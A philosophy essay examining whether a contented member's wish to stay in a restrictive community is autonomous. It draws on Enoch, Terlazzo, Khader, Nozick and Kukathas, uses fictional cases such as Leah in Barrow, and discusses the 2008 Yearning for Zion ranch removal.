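The trouble with the hungry woman's preference may be what she wants. On content-based accounts, some preferences are not autonomous because their objects are bad or wrong. In *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), Natalie Stoljar defends the related intuition that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous, however carefully the woman has reflected. On this view, if Leah wants to stay because she believes that a woman's place is to obey, her preference is not autonomous. If she wants to stay because she loves the valley and the people in it, Stoljar's reason for doubting her autonomy does not apply.

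Enoch rejects accounts that judge whether a preference is a person's own by its content alone. If someone uses unjust means to change another person's preferences from bad to good, the new preferences still don't seem to be her own. He also thinks that any preference could be autonomous in some setting. For example, a woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a society where nobody expects this of women. When the same sacrifice disturbs us, it is largely because of the society the woman lives in, which suggests that the content of her preference is not what bothers us. Pettigrew agrees, and uses Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", a woman so unselfish that she takes the worst piece of chicken and sits in the draught. If a man raised in a fairly equal society had the same preferences, people might find him odd but almost admirable.

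A wish to stay where one grew up is especially unlikely to be a wish for something bad. Tom, who spent three years in the city and came back, wants roughly what Leah wants.

In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), Marina Oshana judges autonomy by the person's social position instead. In her view, an autonomous person actually controls the important parts of her own life, and no one else has the power to take that control away. A slave is not autonomous, however much he approves of his situation. If Barrow's leaders decide where Leah lives, whom she marries and what she reads, her approval doesn't make her autonomous either.

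If Leah has control because she could move in with her cousin tomorrow, then her autonomy depends on an option she has never considered. This reply also ignores her position while she stays, which is the only position she wants. Tom's case is difficult for a different reason. He lives under the same leaders, so he also lacks autonomy on Oshana's account, but his decision to come back seems as good an example of a person's own decision as we are likely to find.

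We can resolve this problem by distinguishing the autonomy of a life from the autonomy of a particular preference. Tom may have autonomously chosen a life with little autonomy. Enoch credits Oshana with a version of this distinction. He says his own question is about preferences and leaves open how far autonomy depends on social relations, so his objections to content-based accounts are not objections to Oshana's account.

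### Enoch's injustice criterion

Rosa Terlazzo's 2016 account also relies on moral judgments, but about the options a person had, not about her preferences. A woman who wants a life of obedience may be autonomous if she had good enough alternatives when she came to want it. Leah had none as a child, so her wish to stay fails Terlazzo's test. One difficulty is that six-year-olds don't choose between ways of life in any community. The test works better if we apply it to the years in which a child grows up and either finds other options or doesn't.

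Enoch says he follows Terlazzo, but he looks for injustice among the causes of a preference. He proposes that a preference is not autonomous if unjust conditions shaped it in the appropriate way. Conditions are unjust in this sense if they violate the rights or entitlements of the person who has the preference. The fox in the fable has suffered no injustice, so his preference passes this test. But suppose he was entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, and Aesop took them away for the sake of the story. If the fox then came to prefer going without them, that preference would not be autonomous.

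This account avoids the problems Enoch found in the others. The hungry woman's preference doesn't pass just because she endorses it, since her endorsement doesn't remove the injustice from its history. A preference that someone improved by unjust means fails, as it should, and no preference fails because of its content alone.

He offers the criterion as a necessary condition for autonomy, not an account of what autonomy is. A preference with no injustice behind it may still not be autonomous, because it rests on a false belief or because the person disowns it. Autonomy is also a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice behind it and the more that injustice contributed to it compared with other causes.

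One exception is that a person can take a preference shaped by injustice and make it her own. Enoch suggests that she may have to understand what was wrong with its origins and then endorse it. He adds that her motives for endorsing it must not have the same defect. This is a demanding requirement for Leah. She now knows the facts about her upbringing, but if she approves of it only because Barrow taught her that a good woman trusts her elders, her approval does not help make her wish to stay her own. It would help more if she could point to something she has learned to value for herself, such as nursing sick neighbours, and explain why she would miss it elsewhere.

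Pettigrew thinks the criterion rules out too many preferences. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who likes to solve his problems on his own. The man finds that he cannot end police intimidation and street attacks by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to love working with them, and he would now choose to overcome the homophobia with them even if he could do it alone. Oppression shaped this preference, since he adapted to being unable to succeed alone. But it seems odd to say that his commitment to his friends and their cause is not his own.

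Enoch might answer that the man has made the preference his own by living with it and finding it good. That seems plausible, but if years of contented experience are enough, the exception will also cover many people in Barrow.

### Shaped "in the appropriate way"

A preference can have an injustice in its history without being suspect. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and holds him for years in a room with little besides a piano. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this preference, but it seems to be his own. Enoch explains that for a preference to be suspect, its shaping has to be sensitive to the circumstances "being, well, unjust", and that the injustice is irrelevant in the piano story. He admits that this does not make things fully clear, and relies on our often recognizing a deviant causal chain when we see one.

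The obvious definition of "sensitive" does not work. It counts a preference as sensitive to injustice if the preference would not have formed under the same conditions had they been just. This gives the right answer for the quarantined patient, who would have taken to the piano in the same way if the quarantine had been lawful. But the fox would also have gone off the grapes if the wind had blown them away. By this test, his preference isn't sensitive to the injustice of what Aesop did and should count as his own, contrary to Enoch's verdict.

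Another reading, which Enoch does not state, fits both cases better. We could ask whether what wronged the person also shaped the preference. Aesop wronged the fox by putting the grapes out of reach, and that is why the fox stopped wanting them. The kidnapper wronged his prisoner by confining him, but the piano gave the prisoner his love of music.

On this reading, Daniel is like Aesop's fox. Barrow wronged him by locking its gates so that he could not leave, and he stopped wanting to leave because he could not.

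Leah's case is more complicated because she has several reasons to stay. She loves the singing on Sundays and is close to her sister. Even if Barrow had no right to close itself off, these attachments are like the piano. She also believes that decent people do not leave. The teaching itself shaped this part of what she wants, so it matters whether the teaching wronged her and, if it did, how much it contributes to her wish to stay. Enoch says in a note that a preference caused by an injustice may still be autonomous if something else would have been enough to cause it anyway. If Leah's love for her sister would have kept her in Barrow without the teaching, her wish to stay may still be her own. It would be very hard for her, let alone a visiting official, to find out whether this is true.

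### A gentle community that hides the alternatives

Barrow treats many of its members badly, so injustice there is easy to find. Denby is gentler. Nobody goes hungry or suffers violence, men and women have an equal say, and the school teaches reading, arithmetic and farming well. But the elders admit no visitors and no books about life elsewhere, and children grow up without hearing that anyone lives differently. Esther, who is thirty, has always lived there. She is happy and has never thought of leaving.

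To apply Enoch's criterion to Esther, we have to know whether hiding the alternatives wronged her. If every child has a right to learn that there are other ways to live, hiding them did wrong her, and her wish to stay is not fully autonomous. If parents may decide what their children learn as long as they look after them well, the criterion gives us no reason to doubt her wish. The criterion therefore depends on a prior theory of what children and members are owed, which is what Denby's elders and their critics disagree about.

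Enoch accepts this dependence, but says we rarely need a complete theory of justice because we can usually rely on paradigm cases of injustice. This works for hunger and beatings, but Denby has neither. He also considers the worry that a very demanding theory of justice would leave few people with autonomous preferences. He replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so such a theory would only make many of our preferences less than fully autonomous, which he thinks is sad but not implausible. Esther might then be somewhat less autonomous than someone who grew up with a library, but much more autonomous than the hungry woman.

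Pettigrew raises the deeper problem that Enoch's criterion may be circular. A society might offer women roles in caring for others and offer men roles that reward looking after themselves. Its women might grow up moderately altruistic and its men moderately self-centred, so that the available roles suit both perfectly. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether its members get what they want and whether those wants should count. But on Enoch's account, whether the wants should count depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter, not just that we couldn't find out the answer.

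Denby is like this too, since it produces exactly the wishes it satisfies. I think we can break the circle, but only by saying that a child is entitled to something regardless of what she later wants. A right to know about other ways of life would be enough. If Esther had that right, the elders wronged her by hiding the books, even if she never misses them. Enoch allows for this, since he says that the injustice cannot be the same loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain, but that it can be an earlier violation of autonomy. We still need an argument for the entitlement, because the criterion does not provide one.

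Pettigrew has since suggested that we look more closely at how a preference forms. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he describes Holt, who has never wanted children and has one only because of heavy pressure from society and a partner. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees the work. Play that once seemed dull and repetitive now seems to be part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from close attention to childcare itself.

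He contrasts Holt with people who adopt a preference in order to avoid punishment, and with people who have heard only one view of what makes a life valuable. The threat of punishment leaves the first group little room to make up their own minds. The second group may have that room but lack the resources to use it, such as access to other ways of thinking.

Esther has some of what Holt has, because she has paid attention to life in Denby for thirty years and knows exactly what it is like. But she has nothing to compare it with. Her appreciation of Denby may well be her own, but she hardly has a preference for it over other places, because she does not know about them. This description seems to me the most accurate, and it doesn't require us to settle first whether the elders wronged her. Enoch could say something similar, since he allows that ignorance alone can sometimes undermine autonomy.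 Pettigrew's own account still needs a judgment about injustice, because in his Blog of the APA piece he asks which *unjust* pressures spoil consent.

### A liberal upbringing

Defenders of closed communities can reply that liberals also shape what their children want. Clare grew up in a large city, where her parents and teachers encouraged her to question authority, choose her own career and marry whom she liked, or nobody. She has never considered joining a religious colony, and the thought of asking elders for permission to travel makes her laugh. Her upbringing explains these attitudes much as Leah's explains why she has never wished to leave her community.

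Frankfurt's account does not distinguish Leah from Clare. Both women endorse their desires at every level, and both learned what to endorse from the people who raised them. Mele's condition does not apply to either, since nobody erased any earlier values. Clare would probably pass Christman's test, and more clearly than Leah, because her teachers encouraged her to reflect. But they taught her to regard reflection as the way to settle such questions, and a believer in Barrow might say that this made her unable to take obedience or revelation seriously.

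Accounts based on content or social position openly favour Clare, because she accepts no norm of female obedience and controls her own life. They will not persuade someone who thinks that obedience to God is the best life, because they assume that it isn't. On Terlazzo's account, Clare had a good range of options even if a life of faith in Barrow was never a live option for her. An adequate range cannot include every way of life, because nobody can grow up in all of them.

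Clare meets Enoch's criterion if her upbringing did her no injustice. Barrow's leaders would say that it did, because it cut her off from the truth. Most liberals would disagree, but each side would be relying on its own theory of justice.

I don't think this makes the two upbringings equivalent. Every upbringing makes some lives unthinkable, so that can't be what is wrong with one. The better question is what happens if someone starts to wonder about such a life. Clare can read about religious colonies, talk to people who live in one, and visit. If she asks her old teachers about it, they may be surprised, but they won't punish her or hide the books. At sixteen, Leah could do none of this. An atheist school that mocked every religion and kept believers away from its pupils would be open to the same objection as Barrow, though less so if the pupils went home to a city full of churches.

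This comparison also suggests that an outsider may ask a community to give its members access to other ways of life, but not to make those lives attractive to them. If Leah had read widely at sixteen and still found city life as absurd as Clare finds Barrow, her wish to stay would be about as much her own as Clare's wish to stay away.

### What each theory implies about the five members

The table shows how the theories apply to the five badly treated members who stay in Barrow, assuming that the leaders deceived Miriam about the danger outside and that each member endorses the decision to stay. For Oshana, the question is whether the member's life is autonomous. For Mele, it is whether his condition about responsibility gives us a reason to doubt the wish to stay.

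| Is the wish to stay the member's own? | Ruth (would lose her children) | Miriam (thinks the outside is deadly) | Daniel (lost his wish behind locked gates) | Leah (never had a wish to leave) | Tom (compared both lives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christman | Yes | No, if she would reject the belief on learning its source | Only if he would accept how he lost his wish | Yes, if the teaching left her able to reflect | Yes |
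| Mele | No reason to doubt it | No reason to doubt it | No reason to doubt it | No reason to doubt it | No reason to doubt it |
| Stoljar | Yes | Yes, as far as norms go | Depends on whether he stays because of an oppressive norm | No, if she stays because she thinks she must obey | Yes |
| Oshana | No | No | No | No | No, though he chose this life |
| Terlazzo | No, her options were too poor | No | No | No | Yes |
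| Enoch | Yes | No | No, unless he has since made it his own | No, if the teaching wronged her and did most of the work | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable, since none of the theorists wrote about Barrow. Stoljar's account concerns norms of femininity, and I have stretched it to cover Daniel and Tom.

Ruth passes Enoch's test because the injustice shaped her options, not her preferences. Terlazzo's test gives a different result because it assesses the options themselves. Neither result makes Barrow's treatment of her acceptable. Whether Ruth's wish to stay is her own hardly matters, because she would tell anyone she trusted that she wants a way to leave with her children.

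The theories disagree most about Leah and Daniel. Frankfurt's account counts both their wishes to stay as their own, as would any account that requires only that a person now agree with herself. To doubt this, we have to look at their history or circumstances. Doubt is fairly easy to justify in Daniel's case, since hardly anyone thinks a community may lock its gates to keep an adult in. Leah's case depends on what Barrow owed her as a child.

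## Whether outsiders may discount a contented member's wish to stay

Even if Barrow wronged Leah as a child, and her wish to stay is therefore not fully her own, outsiders may not be justified in overruling it for her sake. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered women in a similar position, the wives in polygamous Mormon marriages. He thought polygamy badly wronged them, but he opposed using force to end it because they had married voluntarily. He added that anyone dissatisfied with the community had to be free to leave, and he had no objection to missionaries going there to argue against the practice.

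Enoch objects that Mill treats the marriages as beyond question because they are "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it", without asking what had shaped the women's wishes. He calls this a disturbing and rare failure on Mill's part. He isn't sure that Mill reached the wrong conclusion, since he finds it very hard to say whether a state should intervene in such cases.

In a note, Enoch offers two kinder readings of Mill. Mill says that the customs of the world teach women to think marriage "the one thing needful", so it is understandable that many would rather share a husband than have none. He may have meant this more as an attack on ordinary Christian marriage, which his readers took for granted, than as a defence of polygamy. Or he may have meant that a polygamous marriage could be a woman's best option in an unjust society.

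Enoch thinks even this second point doesn't excuse the society, because people usually consent to one thing rather than another. A woman may agree to become a third wife rather than stay single without agreeing to live in a community that offers her only those two choices.

Mill's argument therefore protects the community less than he thought. But even if a woman's consent doesn't justify how her community treats her, it doesn't follow that outsiders are justified in what they want to do to her because her consent is flawed.

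### Having the last word

Enoch distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter that concerns you. Nonalienation is having the matter decided in line with your own deep commitments. The two usually go together, but not always. Suppose a man is deeply committed to staying sober, and a friend who knows he is weak-willed pours away his whisky despite his protests. His life now fits his commitments better, but his friend has taken a decision away from him.

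Leah has the final say on whether she stays in Barrow. But she lacks nonalienation if the commitment that keeps her there exists only because Barrow wronged her. An official who forced her to move to the city would violate her sovereignty without giving her nonalienation, at least at first, because she has no commitments of her own that favour the city. She might develop some after a few years there, but other people would again have chosen the surroundings that shaped her, this time over her objections.

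The flaw in her wish still matters. We normally have a reason not to interfere with people's choices because the choices express their own commitments. Enoch concludes that this reason weakens, and may disappear, to the extent that injustice shaped the choice, which is his test for when a preference fails to be autonomous. He himself calls this conclusion dangerous.

Enoch supports this by comparing interference with help. If a friend has a slightly foolish project, you have some reason to help with it because it's his. You would have less reason if he cared about it only because people who mistreated him had made him care. Enoch admits that this doesn't prove the same about interference, but he thinks it makes the conclusion more plausible.

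The conclusion removes or weakens one objection to interfering with Leah, but it gives nobody a reason to interfere. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as how Barrow treats her. Other objections remain, including one based on her sovereignty.

It also doesn't apply to Ruth, who stays because she would lose her children if she left. She is choosing the least bad option, and Enoch thinks such choices deserve as much protection as any other. Making one may even be a way of taking charge of one's life, since there is some value in picking the least bad option rather than just ending up with it.

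### What a state should do with this

Enoch's paper closes with tentative conclusions about politics, most of which favour restraint. Interventions often succeed only partly and have drawbacks of their own, so a state might have good reason not to prosecute a polygamous husband even if his wife's consent carries little weight. Communities that disagree deeply about justice also have to live alongside each other, which sometimes requires serious compromises. And a state may do better to protect people's choices with a general rule, even if the rule covers some choices that don't deserve protection.

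Officials would also find it hard to know which wishes injustice has shaped. Suppose 100 women tell officials they want to stay in a strict community, and injustice has shaped the wishes of 20 of them. The other 80 either value the life on its merits or are making the best of bad options. If the officials classify each woman correctly 80% of the time, they will identify 16 of the 20 but also misclassify 16 of the 80. Half of the 32 women whose wishes they discount will be women they should have listened to.

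If injustice had shaped the wishes of 60 of the 100, the officials would identify 48 women correctly and 8 wrongly, so they would be mistaken about only one in seven of the women they picked out. But nobody knows the true share in any real community. An accuracy of 80% also seems optimistic for judging what caused someone's wishes decades ago. Enoch adds that finding out might require an inquiry so intrusive that it would itself be wrong.

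He does not conclude that states should always leave people alone. He points out that leaving them alone isn't always clearly the safer choice when a state is in doubt. He also rejects the view that a state must stay neutral on whether a community raises its girls unjustly. Overruling a woman's choice to become a third wife does seem to violate her sovereignty, but he suggests that this objection may be easier to outweigh when nonalienation no longer supports it. He leaves the question of how much easier for later work.

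His most practical suggestion is that the state act earlier. If a state owes its citizens the conditions for an autonomous life, it has already failed by the time a woman faces a choice that injustice has prepared her to make badly. It may have no good way to correct her choice, but it can try to prevent girls after her from facing the same one.

### Whether being adaptive is the problem

Some philosophers think the debate gives adaptation too much importance. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey notes that many of his colleagues treat adaptive preferences as a reason to revise their theories of morality, justice or what is good for a person. He argues that this focus is a mistake and that adaptive preferences are not a special moral category.

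Daniel, who lost his wish to leave while Barrow's gates were locked, shows why this is plausible. The leaders imprisoned him, they treat him badly now, and he has missed most of the life he once wanted. But all of this could have happened to a man who never stopped wanting to leave. People also adapt all the time without anything having gone wrong. A runner whose knees give out may come to prefer swimming, and nobody thinks we should discount her wish to swim.

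If Dorsey is right, an official can justify overruling Daniel only by identifying a wrong or a harm and showing that overruling him would remedy it. Showing that Daniel's preference is adaptive isn't enough. Overruling him mostly wouldn't remedy the wrong or harm, since forcing him out would not give him back his youth.

Adaptation still matters as evidence, though, because the leaders caused the contentment that they cite in their own defence when they point to Daniel. So the leaders can't use Dorsey's argument to justify themselves, even though it removes a justification for outsiders.

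Enoch partly agrees, because he doesn't think adaptation alone deprives consent of its force. If the teenager who lacked the talent to compose now prefers philosophy and lets you take her instruments, you are not stealing them. But if she gave up music because someone lied to her about her talent, her permission may not have its full force. The lie would matter even if the liar was not the person who took the instruments.

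Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates these from irrational ones by asking, roughly, whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. Daniel now has a workshop and old friends in Barrow. If he reflects on how he lost his wish to leave and still wants to spend his remaining years with them, his preference seems rational.

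This test has the same weakness as Frankfurt's account, because Leah learned from Barrow what to endorse. But Bruckner is asking a different question. Even if Leah's wish to stay is not fully her own, she still has to decide what to do tomorrow, and she can only decide with the values she has. That she would endorse her wish doesn't prove that Barrow treated her well, but it does mean that someone who overrules her can't claim to be acting on her considered judgment.

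### When the life has become good for her

Outsiders usually want to overrule a member because they think she would be better off elsewhere. Rosa Terlazzo challenges this reasoning in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), where "prudentially" means in terms of the person's own good. She uses the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which changes what a person values in ways she couldn't have foreseen. If such an experience gives someone an adaptive preference, what she prefers may become better for her, as she now is, than the alternatives. Terlazzo argues that this is true on all the most widely accepted theories of wellbeing.

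She also argues that the same preference can still be objectionable from the point of view of the person's earlier self, who might have been better off becoming someone else. Suppose we could score how well Leah's life goes out of 10:

| Leah's life | Score |
|---|---|
| If she had grown up in the next town | 8 |
| If she stays in Barrow now | 6 |
| If someone moves her to the next town now | 4 |

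The way Barrow raised her left her two points worse off, and an outsider who moved her to the town now would leave her worse off by another two. He would be right that life in the town is better for people who grew up there, but wrong to infer that it would be better for her.

The order of the last two rows is plausible for Esther, who is happy in gentle Denby, but much less plausible for a woman whose husband beats her. People also recover from upheavals, so a bad first year in the town might be followed by twenty good ones. Terlazzo's argument shows only that an outsider can't assume a move would help.

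More troublingly, leaders seem to benefit from shaping their members thoroughly. The longer they keep Leah and the more completely they form her tastes, the stronger the case for leaving her where she is. But Terlazzo's second claim limits this benefit. Leah's contentment at forty doesn't excuse what they did to her at six or entitle them to do the same to today's six-year-olds, who have not yet become people for whom Barrow is the best place.

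Overruling Leah's wish to stay is also a harm in itself. She uses her faith and her idea of a good woman to judge whether she has had a good day, brought up her children well or wasted her life. If officials treat these values as symptoms of mistreatment, they may take away her way of making sense of her life before she has anything to replace it. She may also take them to mean that she isn't able to decide for herself.

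Enoch answers this last worry by saying that calling Leah's preference nonautonomous doesn't question her agency, and that the fault lies in her situation and in those who put her there. He adds that he is looking for true answers, and that whether to announce them is a separate question. This is a good defence of his theory, but it doesn't much help an official who has to tell Leah why he is overruling her.

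The harm an intervention may do to someone's sense of self can't rule out every intervention. The harm depends on the method. Removing a woman from her home might threaten her identity, but a public library in the next town doesn't. If this harm were always decisive, the most thorough indoctrination would get the most protection, since it makes the taught values most central to a person's identity. The objection also covers only how a person runs her own life. A mother may feel that marrying her daughter off at fourteen is part of who she is, but that gives her no right to do it.

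### Members who bargain

So far, Leah has either accepted everything about her community or not. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) describes people who accept one part of their situation while resisting another. A woman might eat last at every meal without complaint and still fight to keep her daughter in school. Khader therefore objects to explaining adaptive preferences as a general loss of autonomy.

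Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we expect them to change it under better conditions. The last part is a prediction, and it can turn out to be false. Khader thinks development workers should find out whether it is true by discussing with people what they want and why, rather than deciding for them.

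A contented member may be making what feminists call a bargain with patriarchy, accepting some restrictions in return for something she values. Uma Narayan discusses women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and wear the veil. They complained that this was uncomfortable and had limited their education, but they valued the respect and standing it brought them. They could not choose the parts of this package separately. An outsider who banned the veil would take away that respect and standing without necessarily giving them more education.

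This view fits Ruth very well and Tom fairly well, since he dislikes the leaders but stays for the life of faith. It is less clear that it fits Leah's wish to stay, because someone who has never thought of leaving can't have traded the chance away. But she may well bargain over other things, such as which of her daughters has to help with the harvest, and an outsider might learn more about her by asking about those than by asking whether she wants to go.

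Ordinary people seem readier than many philosophers to see a woman who endures domestic violence as an agent. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues (2023) surveyed people about such a woman. Respondents often thought that she had adapted, and they tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of her identity. They also showed some tendency to blame her. Gender and political orientation affected people's judgments, but the cultural setting of the story did not.

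The survey doesn't show whether such a woman's wish to stay is her own, and the respondents were not abused wives. But it suggests that the public may not need persuading that she is an agent. The tendency to blame her is a warning that people who think she stays freely may conclude that the violence is partly her fault. Enoch's distinctions are useful here because she can be a full agent, entitled to the last word on where she lives, while the man who commits the violence is entirely to blame for it.

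### The Yearning for Zion ranch

A woman's wish to stay is much harder to respect when children live with her. In April 2008, Texas officials entered the FLDS's Yearning for Zion ranch after a caller to a shelter claimed to be a sixteen-year-old wife whose husband abused her. They never found the girl, and investigators later suspected that a woman in Colorado with no connection to the sect had invented her. But what the officials saw at the ranch convinced them that girls there were in danger, and they took all the children away, including boys and infants.

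According to Ben-Porath, the men accused of rape included the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs. She calls the removal a crude intervention, although it seemed to offer vulnerable members a mass exit. Many mothers said publicly that they wanted their children back and wanted their old life to continue. When officials separated mothers from their older children, they let the women choose between returning to the ranch and going to a safe place elsewhere. Some chose the safe place, and others went back.

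Either choice is hard to interpret. A woman may have gone back because she wanted to live there, or because she knew no one anywhere else. Those who went to the safe place may have wanted to leave, or may have hoped that going would help them recover their children. The state was trying to free these women to choose while it held their children, who mattered most to most of them.

Thirty-eight mothers challenged the removal, and on 22 May the Third Court of Appeals in Austin held that the state had not shown immediate danger, as Texas law required. The court reasoned that a belief system that approves of underage marriage does not by itself put a child in physical danger, and that the state had no evidence of such danger to the boys or to girls who had not reached puberty. A week later, the Texas Supreme Court agreed that the evidence did not justify the removal, and added that judges could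 protect children by less drastic means, such as ordering a suspected abuser to stay away. Three of the nine justices dissented in part because they thought the state could remove the girls who had reached puberty.

The children went home in early June, but some of them had been in real danger. In December, the Texas child protection department concluded in its report, *Eldorado Investigation*, that men had taken 12 girls aged 12 to 15 as wives. In 2011, a Texas jury convicted Jeffs of sexually assaulting two underage girls he had taken as wives and sentenced him to life in prison.

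The courts asked whether particular children were in danger, which seems the right question for the younger girls. They did not have to decide whether anyone's wish to stay was autonomous. A twelve-year-old doesn't have the final say on whether she marries, and neither does her mother, so the girl's saying that she is happy gives her husband no defence. Outsiders can respect a woman's decision to spend her own life in the FLDS and still stop her from marrying her daughter to a man of fifty.

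The hardest case is a wife of sixteen who insists she loves her husband. She is old enough that her wishes should count for something, but the sect has controlled nearly everything she knows about marriage, and she is too young for the state to treat her answer as final. Removing the husband would protect her while leaving her with her mother and sisters. But this works only if officials can find out who is married to whom, and officials at the ranch complained of shifting answers about names, ages and parents. The dissenting justices had a point, because milder remedies like this one are harder to use when a community hides its marriages.

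Taking young people away also does little for them if they have nowhere to go. Young men known as the "lost boys" had already left the FLDS, some by choice and others because Jeffs sent them away, since polygamy works only if there are fewer young men than young women. Ben-Porath reports that leaving was long and painful even for those who chose it, and that many struggled with drugs or unemployment. She suggests that their experiences may make other boys less inclined to leave. The lost boys would have been the most familiar examples of leaving for a boy still on the ranch who had heard for years that the outside world ruins people.

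## Whether freedom from force makes an exit right sufficient

Since outsiders can do so little for people who want to stay, they might settle for ensuring that nobody forcibly stops those who want to leave. Chandran Kukathas thinks a liberal society owes its members no more than that. Much of the idea is already in the last chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which describes a society of many communities, each with its own rules. People may join any community that will accept them and leave when they like. But Nozick saw a problem with people who are bound to want to stay, and he did not think formal exit was enough for children.

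### Nozick's imagined worlds

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world you like and live in it, but so can everyone else in that world. Anyone who would rather live in a world of their own can leave yours. He calls a world that everyone may leave in this way an association, and one that some people may not leave an "east-berlin". He asks what an association would have to be like for everyone to stay.

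His answer comes from economics. Suppose Leah's work would be worth 10,000 a year to any community she lived in, and Barrow gives her only 4,000. Another community would gain by offering her 6,000, and a third by offering 8,000. The bidding would continue until she received roughly what she contributed, so nobody could exploit her for long.

A community does not have to compete for a member who is bound to want to stay. In Nozick's thought experiment, where you create a world by imagining it, you could imagine people who most want to live in exactly that world, "even though in it they are abject slaves". They would never leave, because they could not think of a better place. He therefore forbids imagining a world in a way that logically implies that its inhabitants most want to live there. You could get around this by giving them a past that conditions them to want it, so he also forbids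 describing people in a way that you *know* will cause the wish. He excludes only known causes, on the grounds that someone who doesn't know about a cause can't exploit it.

Nozick uses this restriction to stop people from cheating in the thought experiment, and does not propose it as a law for real communities. Read strictly, it would apply to nearly every parent who hopes that a child will love home. It would cover Barrow's leaders, who know the effect of teaching children that decent people do not think of leaving, but also Leah's parents, who expected their teaching to make her want to stay, even if they taught her only what they believed.

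Robert Nozick lists several ways in which real communities differ from imagined ones. People cannot create the neighbours they want, finding out about other communities and moving to them takes resources, and some communities may try to keep members from leaving by hiding the alternatives from them. He therefore wants a central authority to enforce the right to leave. He writes that there must be some way to ensure children know about "the range of alternatives in the world", but adds that a community might think it important that its young people not hear about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He does not resolve this conflict.

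He demands much less on behalf of adults. He thinks a community may restrict which books circulate, regulate sex and require members to follow its rules or leave. The state may not require an information programme or a waiting period before people join. Still, he thinks it is more reasonable to tell people not to join a community they dislike than to tell them to leave it, because people who have settled and made friends find it hard to go. He has in mind a community that changes after a person joins it, and suggests that she could have bargained in advance for compensation. But what Leah learned as a child matters even more because she never joined Barrow, and so never had a chance to refuse its terms or bargain over them.

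Nozick also explains when bad alternatives make a choice involuntary. Suppose 26 men and 26 women all want to marry, and everyone agrees on how desirable each person is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next pair, and so on, until the last man and woman must marry each other or stay single. Nozick thinks they still marry voluntarily, because everyone who narrowed their options had a right to do so.

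Ruth stays because she would lose her children if she left. By this test, if Barrow has no right to keep them from her, she does not stay voluntarily, even though nobody would stop her from leaving. A formal right to leave is enough only if the community had a right to impose the other losses that come with leaving.

### Kukathas on conscience

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas pictures a liberal society as a sea dotted with islands, each a community with its own rules. Norton (2003) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of the book, that the society is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, even if the islands themselves are not liberal.

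The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Conscience is the most important human motive. It does not always win, but it is what people think should guide them.
2. So nobody should force people to live in a way they cannot accept in good conscience.
3. Some people's consciences do not tell them to value equality, or to choose their beliefs for themselves. A state that imposed these values would force such people to live against conscience.
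4. People should therefore be free to form communities on their own terms, and communities should tolerate one another.
5. A member whose conscience rejects her community's rules can leave. If nobody uses force to keep her there, nobody has forced her to live against her conscience.

The third step is Kukathas's reason for putting conscience before autonomy. His main opponent is the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who thinks people should be free to assess their aims in life and change them. On that view, a state might require a community to tell its women about other ways of life. Kukathas replies that some people reject such self-examination, and that their consciences count too. According to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), he wants to protect freedom of conscience for people as they are, not as reformers would like them to be.

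The fifth step needs two further claims, one about cost and one about knowledge. Kukathas accepts that leaving can be extremely costly, but holds that "the magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom". In his view, a person is free if she may decide whether to bear the cost. In *Living According to Conscience* (2021), Baccarini and Perhat report Kukathas's example of an employer who raises a worker's wage to keep her from quitting. Leaving now costs her more, but the employer has done nothing wrong.

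The claim about knowledge is based on the example of Fatima, a wife and mother in a village who has accepted this role and has no wish to live anywhere else. Kukathas says she is free because she could leave if she wanted to, even if she does not know it. He also says she need not have chosen her life to be free, as long as she has not rejected it.

Kukathas uses the example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, to explain why he thinks such a life can be worth living. The fisherman knows little of the world beyond his district and may have little ability to evaluate his beliefs. But he is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that protecting his view of the world from challenge may be in the man's interest.

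Baccarini and Perhat quote Kukathas admitting that his theory leaves room for female genital mutilation and the physical oppression of women, and that it puts children at the mercy of their groups. He accepts this because he does not want to give a state the authority to decide what is right for people with different moral standards.

### Costs, and a fisherman nobody isolated

Kukathas is right that people can be free to leave even if they must give something up. A man who gives up his inheritance to leave a religious colony was free to leave it. But the wage example doesn't fully support his argument, because it covers only one of two ways to make leaving a greater loss. Suppose we score a member's life at 6 if she stays and 5 if she leaves. A community could make staying better, raising the 6 to 8, or make leaving worse, lowering the 5 to 3 by keeping her from learning to read. Either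 way, she would now lose 3 points by leaving instead of 1. The employer made staying better, which the worker has no reason to resent.

Kukathas is right that how much a member loses by leaving isn't the only thing that matters, but it isn't clear why he ignores how the loss came about. He rules out slavery and physical coercion, so a community may not beat a woman who leaves, but it may make sure that she could not feed herself if she did. His rule is easy to apply, and a state that only has to look for force can do its job without judging anybody's way of life. But a woman who faces starvation outside may have as little real choice as one who faces a beating.

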